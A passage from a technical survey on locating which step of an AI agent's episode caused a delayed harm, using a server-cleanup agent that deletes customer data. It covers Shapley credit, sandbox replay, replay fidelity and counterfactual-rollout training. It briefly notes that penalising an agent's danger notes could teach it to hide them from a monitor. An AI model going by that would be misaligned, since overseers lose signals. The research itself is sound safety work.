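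*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead measures how much the risk of a bad outcome falls when the agent chooses again at a given step and every later one. In the server episode, choosing again from any of steps 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 1 to 0.2, because the agent gets another chance at the edit in step 4. Reading a log at step 2 therefore appears to have the same effect as the edit, 0.8. The effect is 0.2 for steps 5 to 17 and zero after that. Shah avoids blaming step 2 by choosing the latest step with an effect reliably above zero, which is step 17. Subtracting the next step's effect from each step's effect would recover the rises in risk, 0.6 at step 4 and 0.2 at step 17.

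The table compares the rules for two agents that make the same bad edit and then run the cleanup without a dry run. The first agent does a dry run 20% of the time, and the second does one 90% of the time. For the second agent, the edit raises the probability of harm only from 0.025 to 0.1, and skipping the dry run raises it from 0.1 to 1.

| Rule | Dry run 20% of the time | Dry run 90% of the time |
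|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 | 4 |
| First hazard (Lin and colleagues) | 17 | 17 |
| Signal, boundary, harm (*StepSafe*) | 4, 4, 17 | 4, 4, 17 |
| Earliest recoverable step (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 4 |
| Largest rise in harm probability (Shen and colleagues) | 4 | 17 |
| Point of no return (Shen and colleagues) | 17 | 17 |
| Latest step where choosing again helps (Shah) | 17 | 17 |

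The two agents differ only in which step has the largest rise. For the second agent, skipping the dry run was the unusual and harmful choice.

### When two steps cause the harm together

The direct run destroys data only after a bad edit, so part of the harm is due to the two steps together. To divide the harm among steps, Shah considers every set of steps, or coalition. The value $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the probability of harm when the agent repeats its actual actions at the steps in $S$ and chooses again at every other step.

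| Steps where the agent repeats its actual action | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Bad edit only | 0.8 |
| Direct run only | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 |

In the third row, the agent always runs the cleanup directly but makes the bad edit only 25% of the time.

Redoing one action at a time gives a misleading answer. The risk falls from 1 to 0.25 if the agent redoes only the edit, and from 1 to 0.8 if it redoes only the run. These drops of 0.75 and 0.2 add up to 0.95, but the whole episode raised the risk by only 0.8.

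The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It adds the steps to the coalition one at a time, notes how much each changes the value, and averages over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ steps, the share of step $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Two steps have only two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

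$$\phi_{\text{edit}} = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.2) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.25) = 0.675$$

$$\phi_{\text{run}} = \tfrac12(0.25 - 0.2) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.125$$

The Shapley shares again add up to 0.8, but they differ from the sequential split of 0.6 and 0.2. Alone, the edit adds 0.6 and the run adds 0.05. Together they add 0.8, so the remaining 0.15 comes from the combination. The sequential split gives all of that 0.15 to the later step, while the Shapley value divides it equally between the two steps.

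Shah tested his estimator on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimator assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about zero to the third. The total was 0.909, and the exact value is 0.91.

The sequential split is a Shapley calculation that allows only chronological order. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which divides a financial agent's losses among their causes, cites a finding that Shapley variants with a built-in causal order can give counter-intuitive results. Chronological order still makes sense for training, because the agent had not yet chosen between a direct run and a dry run when it made the edit, and the edit's advantage averages over both.

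The edit's Shapley value is 0.675 if a direct run follows and 0.3 if a dry run follows. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.6, the same as the edit's rise. At step 17 the two measures don't agree even on average. After a bad edit, the Shapley value is 0.125 for a direct run and −0.5 for a dry run, a gap of 0.625, while the true gap in harm probability is 1. A trainer who used Shapley values directly in the policy-gradient rule would therefore train the agent too weakly to choose the dry run.

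Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, instead use the values as rewards for each step, which an ordinary training algorithm adds up. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. They also argue that the advantage doesn't capture an action's potential. In one of their games, the first move leads either to a branch where the last move decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. For an agent that plays at random, the average reward is 0.5 in both branches, so the first move has an advantage of zero. Their method gives more credit to choosing the branch where the last move matters.

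The method beat every baseline in a 100-step version of this game with noisy rewards, but several baselines did as well or better without noise. These were small artificial games, and none involved a language model or a safety penalty.

### When either mistake would have been enough

Suppose the agent can make a second mistake at step 9 by marking the customer folder as temporary, and the cleanup also deletes temporary folders. This agent never does a dry run. It makes each mistake independently 25% of the time, and in one episode it makes both.

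Under the but-for test, the simplest test of a cause, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Correcting only step 4 or only step 9 doesn't save the data, because the other mistake is still enough to lose them. By this test, neither mistake caused the harm. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the test can also apply to a set of actions. The data would have survived if neither mistake had happened, so the pair is a cause. Checking sets takes a lot of computation, because 20 steps have more than a million subsets. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) therefore uses a tree search to find causes. Under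 another definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) attributes to the philosopher Sander Beckers, an action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set that is sufficient for the outcome. Each mistake is sufficient by itself, so each is a cause.

Preemption is a related problem, in which one possible cause acts and keeps another from acting. Suppose the agent deletes data that a scheduled job would have deleted at midnight. The data would have been lost either way, so the agent's command fails the but-for test, though most people would say it caused the loss.

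Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known formal treatment of such cases in *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern's later version repeats the but-for test while holding some other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the midnight job deleted nothing, the data survive without the agent's command, so the command is a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that we need independent evidence to treat a possible cause as preempted, and that the two main theories in this tradition violate that principle. A log showing that the midnight job found nothing to delete would be such evidence.

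Holding facts fixed can mislead when later actions depend on earlier ones. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only because he has seen the antidote. If the poison is held fixed, the antidote counts as saving the victim's life, even though there would have been no poison without it. In simulated card games with 12 actions, they found that the Halpern-Pearl definition ignored such dependencies for at least two actions in most games. When they corrected this and a second flaw, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

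The same problem can affect the coalition values. The value 0.25 assumes that the agent still runs the cleanup directly after a different edit. That assumption is harmless in the server task, where the choice at step 17 doesn't depend on the edit. If an agent reacts to its own earlier work, however, the value could rest on behaviour that would never occur. Li and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent choose again whenever the altered history leads to a different situation.

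A trainer can train an agent without determining which step caused the harm in a particular episode. In the episode with two mistakes, the harm probability starts at 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. The mistake at step 4 raises it to 1, so the mistake at step 9 can't raise it further. The sequential split therefore assigns all of the 0.56 increase to step 4 and none to step 9, while the Shapley value assigns 0.28 to each. The agent can still learn to avoid the second mistake under the sequential split, because in the 75% of episodes where the edit at step 4 is correct, a mistake at step 9 raises the harm probability from 0.25 to 1.

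### Why the same edit can stop being a cause

Because the harm probability depends on what the agent usually does next, training can change which step counts as the cause. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad edit and $q$ the probability of a direct run, so the harm probability is $pq$. Reducing $p$ lowers the risk at a rate of $q$, currently 0.8, while reducing $q$ lowers it at a rate of $p$, currently 0.25, so correcting the edit is more valuable at first.

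If the agent learns always to do a dry run, $q$ is zero, and the harm probability is zero both before and after the bad edit. The edit's advantage is therefore zero, so training no longer discourages it. The agent may keep making the mistake in 25% of episodes and repairing it each time. If it does, and a company then uses it on a server with no dry-run option, a quarter of its cleanups will destroy customer data.

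At the opposite extreme, an agent that always makes the bad edit and always runs the cleanup directly has a harm probability of 1 from the start. No step raises that probability, so every step has an advantage of zero and gives no training signal unless the agent happens to try something else. Shen and colleagues face the same limit on tasks where the agent succeeds at most one time in eight, which they classify as doomed from the start, with no failure to locate.

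Li and colleagues show how much the credit a step gets depends on the agent used for comparison. In their small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Compared with an agent that moves at random, nearly all 13 steps of a perfect run get similar credit. If the comparison is instead an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

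For policy-gradient training, the agent's current policy is the right comparison, because the update changes that policy. But the causal-step label can become outdated as the agent learns, and an advantage of zero doesn't mean that an action is safe for other agents or in other environments. A trainer who wants the agent to edit carefully as well as use dry runs could include servers without a dry-run option, or penalise a faulty configuration even when no data are lost.

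### Causing harm and being able to foresee it

An agent can cause harm it could not have predicted. Suppose that on one server in twenty, another program has stored customer data in a folder for temporary files, and nothing the agent has seen reveals this. The agent checks the folder before emptying it only half the time. If it skips the check on one of these servers, it destroys the data.

People usually consider what an agent knew when they assign blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that one influential account separates responsibility, which depends on what caused the outcome, from blame, which also depends on what the agent believed. By that standard, the agent might deserve little blame for losing the data.

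A training penalty must be based on the step's causal effect, averaged over the circumstances the agent could not tell apart. On the unusual server, skipping the check raises the probability of harm from 0.5 to 1, so skipping has an advantage of −0.5. On the other nineteen servers, skipping makes no difference. The average is −0.5 ÷ 20 = −0.025, a small penalty that teaches the agent to check first. If the trainer excused every harm the agent could not have foreseen, the agent would never learn to check. If no check were possible and every available action carried the same risk, the average advantage would be zero, and the penalties would cancel out over many episodes.

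Foreseeability matters more for a monitor, which has to decide from the transcript so far whether to intervene. This is why *StepSafe* records the first signal of danger. But a signal doesn't always add risk. An agent might write in its notes that the deletion pattern looks broad, but that wouldn't change what the cleanup deletes. Penalising the note could teach the agent to stop writing such notes without making the bad edit less likely.

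## How does replaying an episode in a sandbox locate the cause?

The harm probabilities in the server example follow from two numbers that a real trainer doesn't have: how often the agent makes the bad edit and how often it skips the dry run. Sandbox replay measures the harm probabilities directly. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the environment, where the agent can delete data without hurting anyone. The procedure is:

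1. Record the episode, including every command and result, and enough information to rebuild the environment.
2. Pick a step and create a fork there, giving the agent the history it had at that point.
3. Let the agent continue to the end with fresh random choices, then check for harm.
4. Repeat from the same fork. The share of continuations that end in harm estimates the harm probability of that prefix.
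5. Do the same at other steps and compare.

With $K$ continuations, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{H(1-H)/K}$. For a harm probability of $H = 0.2$, that is 0.14 with 8 continuations and 0.07 with 32.

Rerunning the whole task reproduces a failure less reliably than replaying the recorded episode. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that a rerun rarely reproduces a failure because model outputs vary even at the least random setting, outside data change, and retries alter how many times a step runs. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 536 failures by teams of agents, mostly on web tasks. Full reruns reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. Replaying the recorded history up to the faulty step and continuing from there reproduced it 80.78% of the time. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused only two or three recorded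 events, and about 26 points when it reused nine or more.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats an episode as a chain of causes. What the agent has seen determines the probabilities of its next action, the action produces a result, and the result becomes part of what the agent sees next. An intervention changes one link in the chain and lets the agent decide everything that follows. The tool offers five interventions:

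- **Redraw the action.** The same agent chooses again at step 4, and nothing else changes.
- **Force an action.** The agent writes the correct deletion pattern at step 4.
- **Replace a result.** The log that the agent reads at step 10 contains a warning about the pattern.
- **Edit the history.** The instruction now mentions that the server holds customer data.
- **Swap the model.** A different model takes over from step 5.

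For each step, the tool keeps the earlier actions, redraws the action at that step and runs the agent forward $K$ times. The step's effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the share of bad outcomes in those runs. Shah bases attribution on the redraw because it measures how much the outcome depends on the agent's own choice, without anyone having to decide what the right action was.

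The tool reports one confidence interval for the share of bad outcomes and another for the effect. The first is a Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1 even with few runs. The second is a bootstrap interval. To compute it, the tool repeatedly draws $K$ results at random, with replacement, from the $K$ it has, recomputes the effect each time, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the recomputed effects.

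For harms with joint causes, the tool estimates Shapley values by adding steps one at a time to a set, called a coalition, in random orders. It pairs each order with its reverse, so that a step added early in one is added late in the other. The tool runs new episodes each time a coalition recurs, because reusing a stored estimate would make the confidence intervals far too narrow. A single order of 20 steps requires about 20 coalition values, or 200 episodes at ten runs each, so the tool stops when it reaches a set limit.

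Shah checked both estimators on artificial processes with known causes. In a three-step process where the middle step decides the outcome, the redraw method identified the middle step and found no significant effect after it. In the process with two joint causes, the Shapley estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and roughly zero, as described earlier, while the single-step effects added up to more than the true total. These checks show that the estimators work on very short processes, but they don't include a long episode in which the agent could later correct itself.

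### Why an irrelevant step looks guilty

The server task is such an episode. Redrawing the log reading at step 2 also redraws the edit at step 4, so after a harmful run the two steps appear to contribute equally to the harm. The table compares each step's apparent effect with the true rise in harm probability.

| Step where the agent chooses again | Continuations that end in harm | Apparent effect | True rise in harm probability at this step |
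|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 (bad edit) | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 to 16 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 17 (direct run) | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 18 to 20 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Shah's remedy, the point-of-commitment rule, selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The rule gives the right answer in the three-step process because nothing after the middle step affects the outcome.

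On the server, a 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least 3 continuations end safely when the trainer runs 4 per step, or at least 4 when it runs 10 or 40. The next table shows how often the rule would select each step if the trainer tested all 20 steps independently.

| Continuations per step | Steps 1 to 3 | Bad edit (4) | Harmless steps 5 to 16 | Direct run (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
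| 4 | 13% | 57% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 0% | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

With very few continuations, the small effect of 0.2 at the later steps usually goes undetected, and the rule most often selects the edit. With 40, it almost always selects the direct run. In between, it usually selects a harmless step, because each of the twelve harmless steps can pass the test by chance, and the rule takes the latest step that passes. Given enough data, the rule finds the agent's last real chance to avoid the harm, which is useful to know but isn't the step that made the harm likely.

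### Comparing the forks before and after a step

The trainer can avoid the problem by comparing the harm rates of continuations that start just before a step with those that start just after it. For step 2, both sets of continuations resample the later edit and end in harm 20% of the time, so the difference is zero. For the edit itself, continuations from before it resample it and end in harm 20% of the time, while those from after it keep the bad version and end in harm 80% of the time. This difference of 60 percentage points is due to the edit alone.

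In symbols, the redraw effect at step $k$ is $e_k = 1 - H(h_{k-1})$, where $H$ is the harm probability and $h_{k-1}$ is the history before the step. Subtracting the next step's effect gives

$$e_k - e_{k+1} = H(h_k) - H(h_{k-1}) = \delta_k$$

which is the rise in harm probability at step $k$. A trainer who has already run Causal Agent Replay on every step therefore needs no new continuations, only a subtraction.

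The subtraction adds noise because both estimates are uncertain. With 32 continuations per fork, the estimated rise would be about 0.6 at the edit and about zero at a harmless step, each with a standard error of 0.10. The edit would clearly stand out, but the rise of 0.2 at step 17 would be hard to distinguish from the largest chance fluctuation among the harmless steps.

### Finding the step without testing every step

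Running 32 continuations from each of the 20 points in the server episode would take 640 continuations. Shen and colleagues reduce the cost by testing a few widely spaced points and then searching where the probability changes. Applied to the server episode, with every estimate close to its true value, their schedule goes like this:

1. **Screening.** The trainer runs 8 continuations from the start and from the points after steps 5, 10, 15 and 19. The harm rates are about 20%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 100%.
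2. **Bisection.** The harm rate jumps between the start and step 5, so the trainer tests points inside that range, after steps 2, 3 and 4. The jump lies between steps 3 and 4. The schedule follows up to three jumps of at least 0.25.
3. **Confirmation.** The trainer raises the number of continuations after steps 3 and 4 to 32 each, to make sure the jump was not a coincidence.
4. **Point of no return.** The trainer looks for the earliest point from which 24 continuations all end in harm, which is after step 17.

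This takes 160 continuations, a quarter of the number needed to test everything. The last stage uses 48 of them, and a trainer who can see from the record when the data disappeared could skip it.

Shen and colleagues used the schedule on 47 failed episodes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks with automatic tests, and established a point of no return in all of them. The episodes averaged about 61 steps, and each needed about 331 continuations. About 276 of those went to locating the failure, and the other 55 or so only checked steps that transcript judges had pointed to.

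The search was much less reliable at finding the single worst step. When Shen and colleagues simulated it on curves fitted to their measurements, it found the exact step in only 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%. Skipping confirmation reduced the number of continuations needed to 147, but also lowered the rate of exact hits to 16%. The worst step was hard to find partly because 30 of the 47 failures were gradual, with several small drops of similar size.

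In 81% of cases, the agent was only reading something at the worst step, and in 35 of the 47 episodes that step came at or before the agent's first edit. In one repair of the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to focus on the wrong part of the program. Of 32 continuations started before the search, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 started after it did. If harmful episodes follow the same pattern, a trainer who considers only destructive commands or file changes will miss many causal steps.

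The study covered only the 21 of 150 sampled tasks in which the agent succeeded in two to six of eight trial runs. Rare harms would take more continuations to trace. In the earlier variant of the server task, only 4% of bad edits lead to data loss, so the edit raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.04. If the trainer runs 8 continuations after the bad edit, there is a 72% chance that none ends in harm. Separating 0.04 from 0.01 by two standard errors would take more than 200 continuations on each side of the edit.

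### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

Several debugging tools replace a suspect step with a better one and check whether the agent then succeeds. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the record of a failed attempt, propose a faulty step and write a correction to the plan or to an instruction. The agents then run again from that point. On two sets of web and research questions, this turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations and left the others undecided. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result to revise its choice of the faulty step when the correction changes the outcome.

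These tools need far fewer runs than a full curve of harm probabilities, and they suggest a repair. But a correction doesn't show how much a step raised the risk. On the server, forcing a correct edit and forcing a dry run both reduce the harm rate from 100% to zero, so the two steps look equally responsible. *DoVer* also found that several corrections could each repair the same failure.

A correction may also succeed partly by chance. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) returned failed episodes to a checkpoint and tried various repairs. Letting the agent try again without a repair rescued 16% of the episodes, and the study credits a repair only with rescues beyond that rate. Luan and colleagues found that successful episodes can also fail by chance. They reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

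The test in *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) is especially susceptible to chance. It tries three replacements for each step and gives the step a responsibility score of 1 if any of them leads to success. If the server agent chose its later steps afresh after each replacement, a harmless change to step 2, where it reads a log, would be followed by a safe ending 80% of the time. The chance of at least one safe ending in three tries would be 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, so the test would almost certainly count reading the log as a cause.

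*CausalFlow* reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. Only the 201 repairs on a programming benchmark came from running the changed episode. For the other 354, on arithmetic and web-research tasks, the tool predicted the outcome. Prediction may be adequate for arithmetic, but a delayed harm depends on what a later command does to the system.

### Does the fork behave like the original?

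All these comparisons assume that the fork matches the agent's original environment. Shen and colleagues built each fork by starting a fresh container, an isolated bundle of software, and repeating the recorded commands. After each command, they compared the output and the list of changed files with the record, and they discarded the episode at the first mismatch. They could rebuild 70 of 94 episodes (74%). The rest printed values that vary from run to run.

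Restoring a saved snapshot of the environment's state avoids repeating the commands, but the snapshot may omit part of that state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They took snapshots in 24 states and confirmed that each restored copy had the same hash, a short code that changes if any of the saved data change. A scripted agent then continued from each copy, and they compared the result with the original run.

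The restored run diverged from the original in 9 of 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%. The environment's random-number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value. The snapshot did not record the original run's position in that sequence, so the restored run had different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched at both failure rates.

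Comparing copies with one another would have missed the error. In all 24 states, the five copies agreed because they had started from the same wrong position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separately executed reference run. They found no such measurement in the papers on *DoVer*, *REFLECT*, *CausalFlow* or Causal Agent Replay.

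The final grade was the same in every run of their experiment because the scripted agent kept retrying until its tools worked. They did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does. Restoring the generator's position can even bias a trainer's estimate of the average harm probability. In the earlier variant where the cleanup program crashes harmlessly half the time, the harm probability after a bad edit is 0.4, but the estimate will be 0.8 if every continuation repeats the random numbers of an episode in which the program did not crash. The trainer should restore the position to check that the fork is faithful, then use fresh random numbers for the continuations.

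Copying a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory and disk, captures much more. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports mismatches in 2,298 of 237,709 states (0.97%) with this method. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but faulty copies could noticeably distort the estimate if the harm occurs in about 1% of episodes.

### Timers, scheduled jobs and outside services

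A delayed harm is hard to replay because it depends on parts of the environment that have no visible effect for a while and that a check at the fork can easily miss. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt 71 failed episodes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and strictly compared printed output, databases and test results with the record. The ordinary reconstruction matched in 42 episodes, and resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from harmless variations in printed text, but in four episodes the ordinary reconstruction had different data in the phone app even though its output and test results matched.

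In another episode, both reconstructions passed every check. Liu and Lu then ran the same extra program in each. It logged out of the current session and tried to add a playlist using the episode's first login token. This worked in one reconstruction, but in the other the service refused the request because the first and current sessions shared a token, which logging out had cancelled. The list of cancelled tokens was held in memory, outside the databases that the checks compared. A bad configuration can stay hidden in the same way until a later command uses it.

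Harm can also occur after the episode ends. Suppose the server agent schedules the cleanup for midnight instead of running it at step 17. If the episode ends at 11 pm, the data are still there and the check finds no harm. The trainer has to move the sandbox's clock forward and let the scheduled jobs run before checking. The clock must also start from the same time in every fork, or midnight may arrive while the agent is still working in some continuations but not in others.

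Fast sandboxes can make these omissions more likely, because they save time by copying less. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical agent step changes about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of its files, and presents a sandbox that saves only the changes. The table gives average times on software-repair tasks.

| Sandbox | Save a checkpoint | Restore it |
|---|---|---|
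| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copy the files and repeat the commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the language model, so they cause no delay. At these speeds, restoring 331 forks takes about 0.6 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for copying files and repeating commands. Most of the time is then spent running the agent. If each continuation lasts 30 steps, locating the cause of one failure takes almost 10,000 steps.

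DeltaBox restores the process's memory and the files in the task's own folder. It does not restore the operating system's kernel, the network connection or files elsewhere on the machine, which all the forks on that machine share. A job the agent schedules could therefore survive a rollback and run during another continuation. To trace delayed harms, a trainer would have to save and restore such jobs too, or copy the whole machine.

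A sandbox cannot roll back an outside service by itself. Dong and colleagues note that undoing changes such as writes to a remote database requires support from the service, for example a transaction that it can cancel or a second operation that reverses the first. Even reading from a live service can make a replay differ from the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' episodes, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because of too many requests.

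Shah uses imitation tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. A trainer who wanted to replay the loss of Grigorev's database would also need an imitation of Amazon's cloud. It would have to reproduce the details that made the accident possible, including that `terraform destroy` follows whichever state file is in the folder and that the automatic backups are deleted along with the database. If `terraform destroy` didn't follow the state file in the imitation, unpacking the archive would have no effect on the harm probability, and the replay would wrongly rule out that step as the cause.

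## How are replay results turned into a training signal?

Shen and colleagues needed about 331 continuations to analyse one failure. A training run uses tens of thousands of episodes, so running that many continuations for each is impractical. Training can use a noisy estimate for each episode if the errors cancel over many episodes. Several recent methods therefore run only one or a few continuations from a handful of steps and enter the result in the policy-gradient rule.

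### One continuation from each of up to four steps

The simplest version is CRR, which comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. It works like this:

1. The agent completes an episode $\tau$, and a check gives it the reward $R(\tau)$.
2. The trainer picks up to four steps of the episode.
3. At each of them, the trainer restores the environment as it was before the action, and the agent samples a different action.
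4. The agent continues to the end, which gives a forked episode $\tilde\tau_t$ with its own reward.
5. The trainer uses the difference between the two rewards as the advantage of the original action:

$$\hat A_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

All other steps keep the GRPO advantage, which here is the episode's reward minus the group average, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The trainer updates the policy only on the original episode and uses the forks only for comparison.

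In one training episode, the agent read a test file at step 3 and then fixed a numerical bug. In the fork, it read the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance, and failed, so step 3 received an advantage of +1. The fork could have failed by chance, so this pair alone doesn't show that reading the test file mattered.

### CRR on the server clean-up

Li and colleagues trained on task reward, which was 1 if the repair passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise. To apply CRR to the server task, we can replace the task reward with the safety penalty, which is −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, without changing the formula.

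After a bad edit, the average reward is −0.8. The fork must use a different action, so it contains the correct edit and always ends with a reward of 0. The expected contrast is −0.8, but the edit's true advantage is −0.6. The true advantage compares the bad edit with the policy's usual behaviour, which includes that edit a quarter of the time. If the alternatives appear in their usual proportions, the two numbers are related by

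$$\text{expected contrast} = \frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a \mid s)}$$

which here gives −0.6 ÷ 0.75 = −0.8. The contrast exaggerates the advantage of common actions most. After a bad edit the agent runs the cleanup directly 80% of the time, so the direct run's contrast is −0.2 ÷ 0.2 = −1. CRR therefore penalises the direct run more than the bad edit, which reverses the true order.

This does less damage than it seems to, because CRR also gives the better choices too much credit: the correct edit gets +0.8 instead of +0.2. When a step has exactly two options, the two errors together double the average update, whatever the options' probabilities, so the updates at steps 4 and 17 are still the right size relative to each other. This doesn't hold exactly when a step has more than two options.

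### When a fork adds noise

GRPO subtracts a group average, which is fairly steady. CRR subtracts the result of a single run, which has noise of its own, so a fork helps only if its result is closely correlated with the original. Li and colleagues derive the exact condition. If we ignore the fluctuations of the group average, it becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(R(\tau), R(\tilde\tau_t)\big) > \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}\big(R(\tilde\tau_t)\big)$$

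At step 2 of the server task, nothing that affects the outcome has happened yet, so the outcomes of the original run and the fork are unrelated. The variance of the credit doubles from 0.16 under GRPO to 0.32 under CRR. At step 10, both runs contain the same edit. The covariance of their outcomes is 0.12, above the required 0.08, and the variance under CRR falls to 0.08. The best possible baseline would give 0.04. Forks therefore reduce noise at harmless steps after the causal step and increase it at harmless steps before it.

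In the software-repair runs, the covariance between original and forked rewards in similar situations rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end. Li and colleagues point out that a positive covariance doesn't prove that the condition held. In a more direct measurement, they found that the advantages had about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO's.

### Which steps CRR forks

CRR chooses steps by a score:

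$$\text{score}(t) = \mathcal{H}_t\,(1 + 0.6\,w_t)$$

$\mathcal{H}_t$ is the average entropy of the tokens in the agent's command. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all its probability to one token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. The weight $w_t$ is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running tests, 0.75 for other shell commands and 1 for editing a file. The trainer forks the four highest-scoring steps, but only if their entropy is above 0.4.

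The rule finds influential steps more often than chance. When Li and colleagues compared selection rules on 300 episodes, 28% of the steps it chose were in the top 10% by contrast size, compared with 10% of steps chosen at random.

Forking only at high-entropy steps favours file edits, which suits the server task, but it skips edits that the agent makes confidently. If the agent makes the bad edit 99% of the time, the entropy is far below the threshold, so the trainer never forks the edit and gives it only the advantage that GRPO gives every step in the episode. A comparison with a *different* action would be especially useful here. The edit's true advantage has shrunk to −0.008 because the agent now usually makes that edit, but its contrast with the other action would still be −0.8. Li and colleagues skip such steps to avoid comparing the agent with actions that it would practically never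 take.

Even the original agent, which gets the edit wrong 25% of the time, might not pass the threshold. If the correct and faulty patterns differ in one token, that token has an entropy of about 0.56. If the other nine tokens in a ten-token command have zero entropy, the average is only 0.06. To look for delayed harm, a trainer could use the most uncertain token instead of the average, or fork at every change to a configuration file regardless of entropy.

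The weights also disadvantage steps where the agent only reads something, although the worst step was of this kind in most of the failures that Shen and colleagues studied.

### What the forks cost and what they gain

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,472 software-repair tasks, using eight Nvidia H100 chips.

| | GRPO | GRPO, extended | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original episodes | 24,000 | 37,824 | 24,000 |
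| H100-hours | 188 | 321 | 321 |
| Elapsed hours | 23.5 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

CRR takes 71% more time than GRPO to run the same number of episodes. Given equal time, GRPO runs almost 14,000 extra episodes but gains only 0.3 points from them, and CRR finishes 5 points ahead. CRR had already passed GRPO's final score after 10 hours.

CRR's advantage over GRPO depends on forks using little compute. In smaller runs of 48 H100-hours each, CRR reached 36.2% and GRPO 33.4%. When Li and colleagues doubled the compute needed to save, restore and replay states, CRR fell to 34.8%, and when they quadrupled it, CRR fell to 33.2%, slightly below GRPO. These were single runs, so the point at which CRR loses its advantage is approximate.

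Tracing delayed harm would probably take more tokens per fork than the main experiment did, because a fork at the server edit has to repeat most of the episode. The forks in the main experiment generated 42.2 million tokens. If the trainer ran all 96,000 forks that the limit allowed, they averaged about 440 tokens each, compared with about 3,200 for a full episode, so most must have started near the end.

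The benefit also depends on how the trainer uses the forks. In a separate comparison, the trainer ran the same kind of forks but replaced the original episode with a fork whenever the fork scored higher, then applied ordinary GRPO. This method reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for CRR and 33.3% for GRPO alone.

### Repeating the episode with the same luck

As in diagnosis, forking a harmed server episode at step 2 makes the log reading appear to have caused the harm, because the agent also redoes the edit. The data survive in 80% of such forks, so the original log reading gets −1. Forks of safe episodes cancel this penalty, because some of them end in harm and give the log reading +1, but this takes many episodes.

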